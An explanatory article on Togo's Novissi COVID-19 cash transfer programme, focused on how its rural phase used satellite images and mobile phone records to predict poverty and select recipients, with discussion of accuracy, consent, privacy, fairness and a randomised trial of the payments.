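# Cina Lawson and Novissi: how Togo used machine learning to target pandemic cash transfers

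## What was Novissi, and why did Togo turn to machine learning?

Novissi was a cash transfer programme that the government of Togo, in West Africa, launched in April 2020 to help people through the COVID-19 pandemic. The word means "solidarity" in Ewe, one of the country's languages. People registered and received the money by mobile phone, and most of them qualified because they did informal work in a place under lockdown. A rural phase began in November 2020 with money from GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends donations straight to poor people. For that phase, researchers used machine learning (software that finds patterns in known cases and applies them to new ones) to predict from satellite images and phone records who was poorest. The rural phase made Novissi well known abroad, but it was a minor part of the programme, and accounts of Novissi often fail to distinguish it from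 the rest.

### A lockdown, and no list of the poor

More than half of Togo's roughly 8 million people live below the international poverty line, then $1.90 a day, according to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022). Togo recorded its first COVID-19 case in early March 2020. On 20 March the government closed the borders and locked down the capital, Lomé, and three other cities, and on 1 April it declared a health emergency with a night curfew. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) reports that about 90 per cent of the country's workers are informal. These workers, who include taxi drivers, hairdressers and street vendors, have no employer-paid benefits and mostly cannot work from home.

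Little existed to catch them. The largest social assistance programme before the pandemic reached 60,000 households, according to Webster, Boko and Akogbeto, in *G2Px in Togo*, and the cities had almost nothing. Nor did the government have a social registry, which is a database of households and their living conditions that officials use to decide who gets aid. The last census dated from 2011 and held no information on wealth. The national statistics institute had interviewed about 6,170 households in 2018 and 2019 and measured their consumption, meaning what a household uses per person per day, in money. That is the usual measure of poverty where few people have a payslip. But a sample of that kind can only show how poor a region is. It cannot pick out the poor people who live there, and sending interviewers door to door to build a registry was impractical in the middle of a pandemic. (Togo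 has more to work with now. For a later nationwide transfer scheme, officials chose households in the northern Savanes region from census data and then confirmed them through field checks, as described in Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide*.)

The government did have a recent voter roll. The electoral commission had registered voters at the end of 2019, ahead of a presidential election in February 2020, and each voter had stated a home location and an occupation. The roll held 3,633,898 names. Gay notes in *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap* that the national identity database held only a third as many. The commission estimated that the roll covered 87 per cent of adults, but the size of the adult population is uncertain without a recent census, and Aiken and colleagues give a range of 83 to 98 per cent.

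### From *855# to a payment

Cina Lawson, minister for telecommunications and digital policy since 2010, led the launch with Shegun Bakari, senior economic adviser to the president. Lawson had studied public policy at Harvard and worked on telecommunications at the World Bank and for the French operator Orange. She and Bakari oversaw a small technical team that, by Debenedetti's account, built a working platform in ten days. Meanwhile, ministry staff and the phone companies made their payment systems compatible with it. A committee of ministers under the president decided who would qualify and how much they would get.

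People could register on any phone, because Novissi used simple text menus that need neither a smartphone nor an internet connection. A person dialled *855#, chose to register, and typed in the 19-digit number on their voter card, a second code from the card, and their surname. They agreed to share their data and got a text message in reply. The second code was meant to stop fraud. Voter lists from the February election still hung at some polling stations, so anyone could copy a stranger's number, but the second code appeared only on the card.

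The platform then looked the person up on the voter roll to find their home location, occupation and sex. If they qualified, the first payment went to their mobile money account, which is tied to a SIM card and can hold, send and receive money without a bank. The phone companies automatically opened an account for anybody who lacked one. They could do this quickly because the regional central bank had relaxed its rules on opening accounts remotely. Novissi had created 170,278 new accounts by January 2021, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the Poorest and Most Vulnerable in West Africa* (2021). Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues (2023) report in *Novissi Togo*, a case study that the minister wrote with World Bank staff, that most recipients withdrew the money as cash within 48 hours because few merchants took mobile payments.

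The platform crashed on the first day. Debenedetti reports 3.9 million attempted registrations, and Aiken and colleagues report 4.4 million. Both figures exceed the number of voters in the country, so many people must have dialled repeatedly. A week later, nearly 450,000 people had received money.

The design excluded some people from the start. Registration required a voter card and access to a phone, and the menus were difficult for people who could not read. Webster and colleagues describe a focus group in which most participants needed help to register, though the group had only six members.

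In this urban phase men received 10,500 CFA francs a month (about $20) and women 12,250 (about $22.50), each in two instalments. The lower figure is 30 per cent of the monthly minimum wage. The government paid women more partly because they have less schooling and lower incomes on average, and make up an estimated 59 per cent of informal workers. Officials also expected women who headed households to spend the money on essentials. Gay adds that 20 per cent of women had a mobile money account in 2017, against 28 per cent of men, and that the programme encouraged women to open one. About 65 per cent of the recipients in the urban phase were women.

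### Who received what, and when

After the first lockdowns ended in June 2020, the government used the same platform for further rounds of payments as outbreaks and restrictions moved around the country. Togo is divided into about 40 prefectures and 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units. The recipient counts in the table come from *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a randomised trial of the rural phase.

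| Payments | Dates | Recipients | Who qualified | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban phase: Greater Lomé and Tchaoudjo prefecture | April to August 2020 | 567,002 | People with an informal occupation on the voter roll and a home in an area under restrictions | The state, with a French grant |
| Soudou canton | August 2020 | 5,850 | All adults on the voter roll except civil servants | The state |
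| Rural phase | November 2020 to August 2021 | 138,589 | Voters in the 100 (later 200) poorest cantons with predicted consumption below $1.25 a day | GiveDirectly |
| Savanes region | February 2021 | 244,302 | Residents of a region under lockdown, one payment each | The state |

Most other counts differ only slightly. The World Bank's figure of 572,852 for the first phase combines the urban phase and Soudou. For the rural phase, Lawson and colleagues give 138,531, and GiveDirectly's *Innovations in Togo and the future of cash distribution* (2021) gives a rounded 138,000. The difference is larger for Savanes, which Gay puts at 202,339. The higher Savanes figure is more likely to be right, because Debenedetti reports 819,972 recipients of state payments by March 2021, and subtracting the urban phase and Soudou leaves about 247,000.

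Novissi is usually reported to have paid $34 million to 920,000 people, a quarter of the adult population. An algorithm chose among applicants only in the rural phase, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the recipients. Devex's *How machine learning and new data sources can better target aid* gives the overall total shortly after describing the rural expansion, so a reader could easily think that the algorithm chose all 920,000. The rural phase's share of the money was larger than its share of recipients, because rural recipients got five payments each while people in Savanes got one. Lawson and colleagues put rural spending at $10 million, close to 30 per cent of the total.

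Lawson and colleagues give a headline figure of "over 920,000", but the four rows of the table add up to about 956,000, and the two delivery models they describe add up to 958,503. Double counting could explain some of the gap, because 36,090 of the 49,083 people who qualified for the rural phase in its first three months were on the roll in Savanes, where the one-off state payment also went out. The rural phase makes up roughly 15 per cent of any of these totals.

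The monthly payments were smaller in the countryside. In the trial paper, Aiken and colleagues give 8,620 francs for women and 7,450 for men, or about $15.50 and $13. Lawson and colleagues give 8,170 and 7,000. The 450-franc difference in both cases looks like an allowance for withdrawal fees, though neither group explains it.

### Why occupation would not do in the villages

The first selection rule reached informal workers, as the government intended. Officials had classed 2,328 occupations on the voter roll as informal, and more than 99 per cent of the recipients whom Webster and colleagues examined worked in the urban informal sector. The lockdown had stopped these people from earning, but as a group they were not the poorest in Togo. A dressmaker in Lomé who had to close her shop lost her income, but in a normal month she might have been better off than most farmers in the north. On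 the national measure, 59 per cent of rural people are poor, compared with 27 per cent of people in towns.

When the government decided to extend Novissi to the rural poor, it changed the programme's purpose, and the old rule of selecting people by occupation no longer fit. The rule also had a practical defect. In GovInsider's *How Togo is using mobile and satellite data to reach the vulnerable*, Lawson explained that occupation had worked as a criterion in the towns but not in rural areas, where most people are farmers or informal workers. If nearly everyone in a village has the same occupation, selecting by occupation includes nearly everyone or nearly no one.

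According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the government and GiveDirectly at first had only enough money to pay roughly 57,000 of the 580,000 or so citizens in the 100 poorest cantons. The government considered geographic targeting, which means paying everyone in the poorest areas regardless of their own circumstances. It had already opened a round of payments to the whole canton of Soudou, though it chose Soudou because of an outbreak rather than poverty. But 57,000 payments would have covered everyone in only about ten cantons of average size, leaving the other ninety with nothing.

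The government wanted the money to go to the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. It chose 100 as a compromise, to focus on the poorest villages without concentrating too heavily on a few regions. Officials could not identify these cantons or people with the data they had. The household survey was too thin to rank cantons, and apart from the voter roll, they had very little information on individual villagers. Satellite images were meant to help identify the poorest cantons, and phone records the poorest people within them.

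### Who did what in the rural phase

GiveDirectly supplied the cash and sent it directly to recipients' accounts. It also helped publicise the scheme and phoned recipients and other villagers to check that it was running properly. Lawson's ministry ran the platform, the registration and the call centre, as it had in the urban phase.

Five academics developed the selection method and evaluated the results: Joshua Blumenstock and Emily Aiken at the University of California, Berkeley, Dean Karlan and Christopher Udry at Northwestern University in the United States, and Suzanne Bellue at the University of Mannheim in Germany. Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that researches anti-poverty programmes, joined the government and GiveDirectly in planning the expansion from July 2020 and supported the research team.

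The World Bank financed the phone surveys the researchers needed, the testing of the method, and equipment for the platform, but not the rural transfers themselves. It also put $72 million into Togo's wider delivery systems, including a new national identity system. It published two of the fullest case studies of Novissi, one with Lawson as first author, so much of what is known about how the programme ran comes from people who funded it or were in charge of it.

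Togo's two phone companies provided records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, along with data and mobile money use, but not the content of calls or messages. Only the researchers had access to these records, and neither the ministry nor GiveDirectly saw anyone's predicted consumption. The ministry got a list of phone numbers. When a villager dialled *855#, the platform checked whether the voter roll placed them in an eligible canton and whether the number they were calling from was on the list.

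## How did satellite images and phone records decide who was paid?

The researchers used different data to prepare the platform's two lists, one of eligible cantons and one of phone numbers. They finished both before rural registration opened on 2 November 2020.

### Ranking the cantons

The ranking built on an existing project, described in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers divided poorer countries into 2.4 km by 2.4 km squares and estimated the relative wealth of the households in each square. They used software to compare descriptions of the surroundings with wealth in places where survey teams had interviewed families about their possessions. The software found which features went with wealth and used them to estimate the wealth of squares that no interviewer had visited. For Togo, the surveys came from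 neighbouring countries, according to Aiken and colleagues in their 2022 paper on the method.

Much of the description came from satellite photographs. Innovations for Poverty Action cites metal roofs and good roads as signs of wealth, and certain kinds of terrain and weather as signs of poverty. Lawson and colleagues also list other inputs, including night-time light, rainfall, road density, and Facebook's counts of cell towers, wifi points and mobile devices.

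Togo has 10,119 of these squares, or about 25 per canton. The researchers scored each canton by averaging the scores of its squares, weighted by population. For example, an invented canton has three squares, scored on a scale where lower numbers mean poorer. The first square has 3,000 people and a score of −0.8, the second has 1,000 people and a score of −0.2, and the third has 1,000 people and a score of 0.4. The plain average is −0.2, but the weighted average is (3,000 × −0.8 + 1,000 × −0.2 + 1,000 × 0.4) ÷ 5,000 = −0.44, because most people live in the poorest square. The 100 cantons with the lowest scores became eligible first, and the next 100 followed in April 2021.

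To check the map, Aiken and colleagues compared the canton scores with average consumption in the 2018–2019 household survey, which covered about two-thirds of the cantons. The correlation was 0.57, meaning the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in surveyed consumption between cantons. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the survey rather than the map, because interviewers visited only twelve households in each sampled area, too few for a reliable canton average.

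Accounts differ on which map was used to pick the cantons. Aiken and colleagues describe the public wealth map. Lawson and colleagues describe a map of consumption, and report that the researchers trained it on Togo's own 2018–19 survey, which covered 9 per cent of the squares. They also mention wealth estimates, so there may have been two maps. If so, the 0.57 would be evidence only for the public map, because a map trained on the survey would naturally agree with it. Lawson and colleagues also cite a better result for the wealth map, which explained 84 per cent of the variation in wealth between cantons in Togolese data not used to train it. But that test measured possessions, and they note that Togo had no second set of consumption data for testing the consumption map.

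### A phone survey to train the model

Everyone in a canton had the same canton score, so to rank individuals, the researchers needed a sample of people for whom they knew both living standards and phone use. In September 2020, interviewers from the national statistics institute phoned numbers from the operators' logs, concentrating on subscribers who appeared from their calls to live in the 100 cantons. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes and covered household make-up, possessions and well-being.

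Aiken and colleagues report that 35 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey (Lawson and colleagues give 28 per cent), and 8,915 responses were usable. The team gave extra weight to responses from the kinds of subscriber less likely to answer. Only 23 per cent of the respondents were women. About a third named a home canton outside the eligible hundred, partly because call logs allow only a guess at where someone lives, and partly because some villagers were unsure which canton they lived in.

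Measuring consumption in the 2018–19 survey had taken a three-hour visit and questions on more than 200 items. For the phone survey, the researchers instead used a proxy means test, which estimates consumption from a few easily observed facts. From the earlier survey, they picked the 12 facts about possessions and household make-up that together best predicted consumption, and calculated a weight for each. They then applied the weights to the answers people gave by phone to estimate each respondent's consumption in dollars a day. The model was trained to predict that estimate from phone records alone.

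So the training target was itself a fairly loose estimate. Nationally, the proxy means test explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. Even a version built specifically for rural households, which differ less from one another, explained only 17 per cent of the variation among them. Lawson and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the weights came from a survey that predated the pandemic, and possessions, schooling and family size change slowly. A trader who lost her income in April 2020 but kept her motorcycle would have looked no poorer than before. The model was therefore better suited to finding people who had long been poor than those the pandemic had just made poor, which fitted the government's aim for the rural phase.

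### From phone records to a prediction

The researchers turned each subscriber's records into between 857 and 1,042 numbers, called features, depending on the period. About 700 described calls and texts, such as how many the person made, how many different contacts they had, and how far they moved between towers. The rest covered calls from each of the 40 prefectures, international calls, mobile data use, and the size of mobile money payments and balances.

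The team used gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the target from the features. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an estimate. The software itself picks the questions that most reduce the error. In an invented example, the first question is whether a subscriber made more than half their calls from a certain northern prefecture. If so, the second is whether they used any mobile data, and the estimate is $1.70 a day for those who did and $1.20 for those who did not. A single tree is crude, so the software builds a second tree to predict the errors of the first and adds a small part of that correction to the estimate. It then builds a third tree for the errors that remain, and so on. The team tried versions with 20, 50 and 100 trees.

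To test the model, the team divided the respondents into five groups and made predictions for each group after training on the other four. The predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test. Phone records therefore accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in the test, which itself captured only part of the variation in consumption. The model needed many features to reach this level, since a subscriber's total spending on calls and texts had a correlation of only 0.13 with the test.

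Location mattered most, especially how a person's calls were spread across prefectures. Night-time calling, mobile data and mobile money were also important. Aiken and colleagues measured importance by counting how often the decision trees used a feature, so the ranking does not show whether calling at night, for example, is associated with wealth or poverty.

A model using only the location features reached a correlation of 0.35, and adding the other phone features raised it by only 0.06. This result is partly circular because the proxy means test included prefecture, so a model could partly reproduce the target by predicting where someone lived. Circularity does not fully explain it, because the gap was also small in the national survey, where the target was measured consumption. There, location alone gave 0.42 and the full set of features gave 0.46.

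Phone records were much better at identifying poor areas than poor individuals. When the team trained a model on the national survey and averaged its predictions over each prefecture, the correlation with surveyed consumption was 0.92. Averaging partly cancels out errors about individuals, but it doesn't correct the prediction for any one person.

### The cut-off, and two applicants

The team then ran the model on all 5.83 million phone numbers active between March and September 2020. Every number with predicted consumption of $1.25 a day or less went on the list. Lawson and colleagues put the total at roughly 750,000 nationwide, though only people from the eligible cantons could receive money.

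The $1.25 cutoff depended on how much money GiveDirectly had, and was not an official poverty line. The money was enough to pay about 29 per cent of the people who registered in the eligible cantons, and 29 per cent of the predictions for the survey respondents fell below $1.25. (The 57,000 payments planned at first would have reached only about one in ten of all citizens in those cantons, but many of them would never register.)

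Afi and Kodjo, two invented applicants, illustrate the rule. They are neighbouring farmers in an eligible canton, and each lives on about $1.20 a day. Afi makes a few short calls, all from her home prefecture, and never uses mobile data. The model predicts that she lives on $1.10 a day. When she registers, the platform looks up her canton on the voter roll and finds her number on the list, and her first payment arrives within minutes.

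Kodjo spent part of the summer working in Lomé, and his brother sends money for their mother through Kodjo's account. The model predicts $1.45 for him. The platform confirms his registration, but he is not paid. Lawson and colleagues explain that applicants like him received no refusal because they might qualify later if the rules changed, and that the call centre told them this if they rang. The call centre could not have told him his score because the ministry never received it.

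Even with a low prediction, Kodjo would not have qualified if his voter card had placed him in Lomé. He also could not have qualified with a newly bought SIM card, because the model needed at least one outgoing call or text from the preceding months.

### Why the survey had to be fresh

Togo already had a household survey from 2018 and 2019 that included phone numbers. Reusing it would have saved the cost of phoning thousands of people. Aiken and colleagues tested this option on 7,064 respondents to the 2020 survey whose numbers also appeared in the 2019 phone records. They compared the model trained on the 2020 survey with one trained on the old survey, applying the old model first to current phone records and then to old ones.

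When the model and phone records were 18 to 24 months out of date, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 per cent and precision by 10 to 14 per cent. Accuracy is the share of people correctly classed as poor or not poor, and precision is the share of those selected who were among the poorest 29 per cent. These losses were nearly as large as the advantage of phone-based targeting over geographic targeting.

A model becomes less accurate over time because people change how they use their phones, some become richer or poorer, and some change numbers. In the 2020 survey, 21 per cent of the numbers had not been on the network in 2019, so they could not be scored from old records. The test may overstate the effect of time alone, because the older survey was national and face to face, while the 2020 survey was by phone and concentrated on the poorest cantons. When the programme expanded to 200 cantons, the team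 ran another survey in March and April 2021 and retrained the model.

If each new round needs a new survey, getting more out of fewer interviews would help. Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) tested ways to do this in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, using the 2018–19 data from Togo. They simulated surveys that picked each new batch of respondents from the people the model was least certain about, or from the regions where it did worst. None of these strategies did better than picking people at random. The simulations assumed that every interview costs the same, which is reasonable for phone surveys but not for visits to remote villages.

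### Who had agreed to this?

The survey respondents had agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records. People who registered for Novissi also consented to the use of their data "for program administration", according to Innovations for Poverty Action. But the model scored every active number in the country, and most of the people using those numbers never applied. Those who did apply gave consent only after they had been scored, because the list was already in the platform when they dialled. Agreements between the University of California, Berkeley and the two phone companies gave the researchers access to the records.

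The team could have let people register first and scored only those who agreed. That would have delayed the payments, which went out within minutes, and ruled out the text messages the programme sent inviting likely recipients to apply. Informed consent would have been difficult in any case, because few people know what phone companies record. GiveDirectly has since interviewed 67 recipients in Malawi and Kenya to find out how best to explain this kind of scoring.

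Before the analysis, the researchers pseudonymised the data by replacing each phone number with a code. They kept the data on secure university servers under a plan that Berkeley's ethics committee had approved. The final list had to contain real phone numbers, so the team must have kept some way of matching the codes to the numbers. The ministry never saw a score, but anyone with the list could tell that the model had estimated that every subscriber on it lived on $1.25 a day or less.

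Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that codes offer limited protection, because it is often possible to identify some of the people in pseudonymised phone records. Few people move between the same places at the same times, so someone who knows where a person was on a few occasions may be able to find the one record that fits. The paper mentions differential privacy as a promising line of research. This technique adds random noise to data or results, which makes it hard to tell whether any one person's records are included.

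### What villagers worried about

Experts on data privacy mostly worry about what governments and companies might do with phone records. In *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) studied whether people in rural Togo shared these concerns. Two of the researchers, Aiken and Blumenstock, had also helped build the targeting method.

The team interviewed 124 people between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 32 people in three villages answered questions specifically about privacy. In the first interviews, held by phone, some people thought that the phone companies recorded what they said in calls, so the researchers made picture cards showing what phone records contain. When they tested the cards in two villages in December 2022, people understood the records better, but many still could not picture how anyone might use them to help or harm people. For the main interviews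 in 2023, the researchers also wrote short stories to read aloud about possible uses of the records.

Above all, people wanted to hide the state of their finances from those around them. Of the 32, 14 spoke of the shame of others learning they were short of money. Nine feared jealousy if they were doing well, often because a jealous neighbour might turn to witchcraft. Six worried about losing control of their money, usually to a husband or wife.

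Fifteen people discussed phone records in particular, and 11 of them worried mainly about people nearby seeing the data, rather than distant institutions. A man called Soumbalo in the study did not want his wife to see his mobile money transfers, because they would reveal an affair. He did not mind the government seeing them, because "they can't envy me". Only one participant, a 60-year-old man, raised the experts' concern about surveillance, saying that a person with a phone "has nowhere to hide".

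Thirteen people heard four stories about a government using phone records. In two stories, the government used them to help people, by giving money to the poorest or by timing announcements to avoid religious services. In the other two, it used them to force the poorest to work or to punish people who did not practise a religion. All 13 approved of the helpful uses and rejected the harmful ones, but ten also doubted that the records would give a true picture. One woman said the money in someone's mobile account may belong to somebody else, which is a practical objection to the Novissi model because account balances were among its inputs.

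The interviews are too limited to show whether rural Togolese people mind state access to their phone records. Only 32 people took part, and 28 of them had registered for Novissi. Participants often assumed at first that the interviewers came from the programme, which Kahn and colleagues think may be one reason so many saw the government as a source of help. The interviewers did not ask about political views, and people who oppose a government may have more to fear from it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that participants who did not mention a concern had not necessarily rejected it.

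The two sets of worries can call for opposite remedies. Some privacy experts want communities to hold their own data, so that states and companies have less power over them. In these villages, a local elder could end up holding the records, which is close to what the participants feared most. Kahn and colleagues suggest strict limits on who may use phone records, for what purpose and for how long, regardless of who holds them. They also recommend that aid programmes use phone menus that do not reveal who is receiving money, because several people may share a handset.

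## How well did the method find the poorest, and did the money help?

The research team evaluated the rural phase by simulating different selection rules on survey data to see how many of the poorest people each would select, and by running a randomised trial to see whether the payments made recipients better off.

### Simulating the choice

In their 2022 paper, Aiken and colleagues simulated each rule on the 8,915 respondents to the September 2020 phone survey. Each rule selected 29 per cent of them, the share GiveDirectly could afford to pay. The researchers then calculated each rule's exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29 per cent that it missed. They repeated the exercise for a hypothetical nationwide programme, using 4,171 households from the 2018–19 survey whose phone numbers appeared in the operators' records.

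The geographic rules selected everyone in the poorest prefectures or cantons until the program was full. One occupation rule favored informal workers, as the urban phase had. The researchers designed the other, which started with farmers because they had the lowest average consumption of any occupation.

| Rule | Poorest found, rural programme | AUC, rural | Poorest found, imagined national programme |
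|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-based targeting | 47% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Farm workers first | 41% | 0.61 | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures | 39% | 0.64 | 45% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 0.59 | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 0.57 | 40% |
| Random choice | 30% | 0.50 | 29% |
| Informal workers first | 22% | 0.45 | 24% |
| Asset index | 30% | 0.55 | 54% |
| Poverty scorecard | no data | no data | 60% |
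| Proxy means test | no data | no data | 63% |

AUC summarises how well a rule ranks people by poverty over all possible cut-offs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose there are 1,000 phone users in the eligible cantons, and 290 of them count as the poorest. Phone-based targeting selects 290 people, finds about 136 of the poorest and misses the other 154, whose payments go to people who are better off. Choosing the poorest prefectures finds about 113 of the 290, choosing the poorest cantons about 96, and selecting people at random about 85. Phone-based targeting was clearly better than the geographic rules the government had considered, but it still missed more than half of the poorest.

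The informal-work rule was worse than random selection at finding the poorest, but its purpose in the urban phase was to help people the lockdown had stopped from working.

Many of the people selected by mistake were poor too, since 76 per cent of the respondents were below the $1.90 poverty line. Of the people selected by phone-based targeting, 87 per cent were below that line, compared with 86 per cent when selecting the poorest prefectures. Phone-based targeting was better at distinguishing the very poor from the poor, which matters most when there is only enough money to help a few people.

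### Where the headline figures come from

According to the paper's summary, the method reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent relative to geographic targeting. These are percentages of the error rate, and the two ends of the range come from different programmes. In the rural programme, which Togo actually ran, choosing the poorest cantons missed 67 per cent of the poorest and phone-based targeting missed 53 per cent, a reduction of 14 percentage points, or 21 per cent. Relative to targeting by prefecture, the reduction was 13 per cent. The 4 per cent figure comes from a hypothetical national programme, where the error fell from 52 to 50 per cent.

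The summary also reports that phone-based targeting increased exclusion errors by 9 to 35 per cent relative to methods that need a social registry. This range comes only from the national simulation, where phone-based targeting missed 50 per cent of the poorest. An asset index, which scores households by their possessions, missed 46 per cent, a ten-question poverty scorecard 40 per cent, and a proxy means test 37 per cent. Togo had no registry, so it could not use any of these in 2020. The proxy means test also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey. In practice, such tests become less accurate as they age.

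In the rural simulation, the asset index identified only 30 per cent of the poorest, no better than chance. But this was a weak version of an asset index, because the phone survey covered just ten possessions and three of them (a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle) dominated the index.

A less accurate method may be the better choice if it is much cheaper. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods in Bangladesh and again found proxy means tests the most accurate, but phone-based targeting was more cost-effective where the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen.

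Aiken and colleagues also estimated how much good each targeting rule would do with a fixed budget of $4 million. They divided the money equally among the people selected and added up everyone's utility, using the formula (y + b)^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). Here y is a person's consumption, b is the payment, and ρ sets how quickly money loses value as people get richer. They set ρ at 3, which makes a small extra sum worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. Phone-based targeting gave the highest total utility in the rural programme and roughly tied with geographic targeting and the asset index in the national one. They assumed the whole budget went to recipients, with nothing deducted for the cost of surveys or analysis.

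### How far to trust the comparison

The rural simulation had no direct measure of who was poor, so the researchers treated the proxy means test as the truth. The test captured less than half of the variation in consumption, and they had also trained the phone model to predict its results. If the test wrongly rated a family as very poor because of where it lived, the phone model could make the same mistake and the simulation would score it as correct. The simulation could also overstate the accuracy of prefecture targeting, because the test included prefecture.

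The team checked whether this had distorted the ranking. When they used the proxy means test as the true measure of poverty in the national simulation, every method scored higher, but the phone method improved only slightly more than the others. They also ran the simulation on only the 2,306 rural households in the national survey, using measured consumption as the true measure. Every method did worse, but phone-based targeting was still substantially better than choosing cantons. So the advantage over canton targeting looks real, but the 47 per cent would probably be lower if the researchers could have measured consumption in the 100 cantons.

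In the national simulation, simply choosing farm workers found 52 per cent of the poorest, while using phone records found 50 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. Choosing farm workers required only the occupations on the voter roll. It worked less well in the poorest cantons, where farmers made up 41 per cent of the respondents, more than the budget could cover.

The people who built the method also designed the tests and chose the alternatives. But they included the farm-worker rule, which the government had never considered and which beat their own method nationally. Outsiders can ask the statistics institute for the survey data. The phone records are confidential, so repeating the full analysis would require the cooperation of the phone companies and the government.

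### Was it fair to women and minorities?

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the method treated some groups worse than others, grouping people by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They compared the share of each group that the method selected with the share that was truly among the poorest. If 30 per cent of a group were among the poorest and the method selected 25 per cent, it under-served that group by five percentage points. They also compared people's predicted and true places in the poverty ranking, to see whether the method consistently made some groups look richer than they were.

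Phone-based targeting did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and the researchers found no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups. There were small differences between groups. No method was perfectly even, and the geographic methods were the most uneven.

The audit is less reassuring than it sounds, especially about women. It used the 2018–19 survey and the characteristics of household heads, so it counted women only if they headed households. A farmer's wife was left out because her household counted under her husband. The survey did not record whose phone number a household had given, so the phone records might not have belonged to the head. The audit also covered only households with a phone.

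### The people who never reached the algorithm

In the 2018–19 survey, 71 per cent of rural men and 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Ownership had probably risen by the time the rural phase began. People could also register on a borrowed handset if they had a SIM card. They could register only one voter card per SIM, so a couple with a single SIM had to choose whose voter card to use.

Phone sharing was common. In *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2022) tracked the movement of SIM cards between phone card slots. In October 2020, 22 per cent of SIM cards were used in more than one slot, and 7 per cent of slots held more than one SIM card. These figures probably understate sharing, because the records cannot show several people using the same handset and SIM card. However, some SIM cards may have moved between two slots in one phone, which would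 make sharing look more common than it was. Among people who registered for the rural phase, phones linked to women were 17 per cent more likely to be shared than phones linked to men. Sharing was also more common among people under 30 and in the countryside.

If a husband and wife share a SIM card, the model makes one prediction from their combined calls, and that prediction decides whether the person on the voter card gets paid. Aiken and colleagues report from field observation that men who owned the only phone in a household often registered their wives' voter cards, since women received larger payments. The programme's records would then list a woman as the recipient, but nobody could tell from them who controlled the money.

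The payments also increased SIM card sharing. In January 2021, cards that had received money were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be shared than those of people still waiting for payment. The researchers point out that this meant more contact between people during a pandemic, which a programme run by phone was supposed to avoid.

The voter card requirement excluded up to 17 per cent of adults. But among voters, more people missed out because they did not apply than for any other measured reason. The eligible cantons had 528,562 voters, and Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of them tried to register. For voters whose phone records would have qualified them, the estimate is 35 per cent. The programme had advertised on the radio, sent text messages and worked through community leaders. Those who did try to register were somewhat poorer, with estimated consumption of $1.45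 a day against $1.62 for all respondents to the phone survey.

Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried to register, 176,517 succeeded, and the average registration took four attempts. The model had no prediction for 27 per cent of registrations in November and December 2020, because they came from SIM cards that had made no calls and sent no texts between March and September. Some people had probably bought a SIM card to apply, and others may have registered a relative on a spare one.

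Multiplying all these rates together would understate the share of the poorest who got through, giving only a few per cent, because the same people are often excluded at more than one step. Someone without a voter card is more likely to lack a phone too, and the 40 per cent who tried to register already leaves out voters who could not get hold of a phone. The algorithm's success rate also depends on who applies. It found 47 per cent of the poorest among all survey respondents, but 61 per cent among those who had a voter card and managed to register.

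The poorest 29 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons numbered about 153,000. In the first three months, 49,083 people registered and qualified. Even if all of them had been among the poorest 29 per cent, the programme would have missed more than two-thirds of that group at that stage, though more people registered later.

### What the money did

The randomised trial included those 49,083 people. There was not enough money to pay them all at once, so the researchers chose at random who would be paid first. The 27,673 chosen received five monthly payments of $13 to $15.50, starting when they registered. The other 21,410 got the same total from June 2021. Nobody had told them to expect the money, so they could not borrow against it or spend it in advance.

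The algorithm had already found everyone in both groups eligible, so the trial shows what the cash did for the people selected. It would have worked the same way if the government had selected them by lottery. To test the selection, researchers would have had to compare places that used different rules. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a policy page from a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, blurs the effects of the targeting and the cash. It credits the targeting approach with helping to enrol 138,500 people and with improving food security and mental health, but those improvements came from the cash.

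Interviewers phoned people from both groups in May 2021, before the second group had been paid. They did not know who had received money and did not mention Novissi until the end of the call. They tried 24,294 numbers and got 9,511 usable interviews. The completion rate of 39 per cent did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had named seven outcomes in advance.

Food security rose by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07, according to Aiken and colleagues in the trial paper. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size moves a person in the middle of a group of 100 up two or three places. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance. People also rated their own economic status 0.04 standard deviations higher, but this could be due to chance once all seven outcomes are taken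 into account.

The trial found no clear effect on financial health, access to health care, how much people worked or financial inclusion, meaning the use of bank accounts and mobile money by others in the household. The trial paper's estimate for financial inclusion was 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error three times as large, but J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact* lists financial inclusion among the gains.

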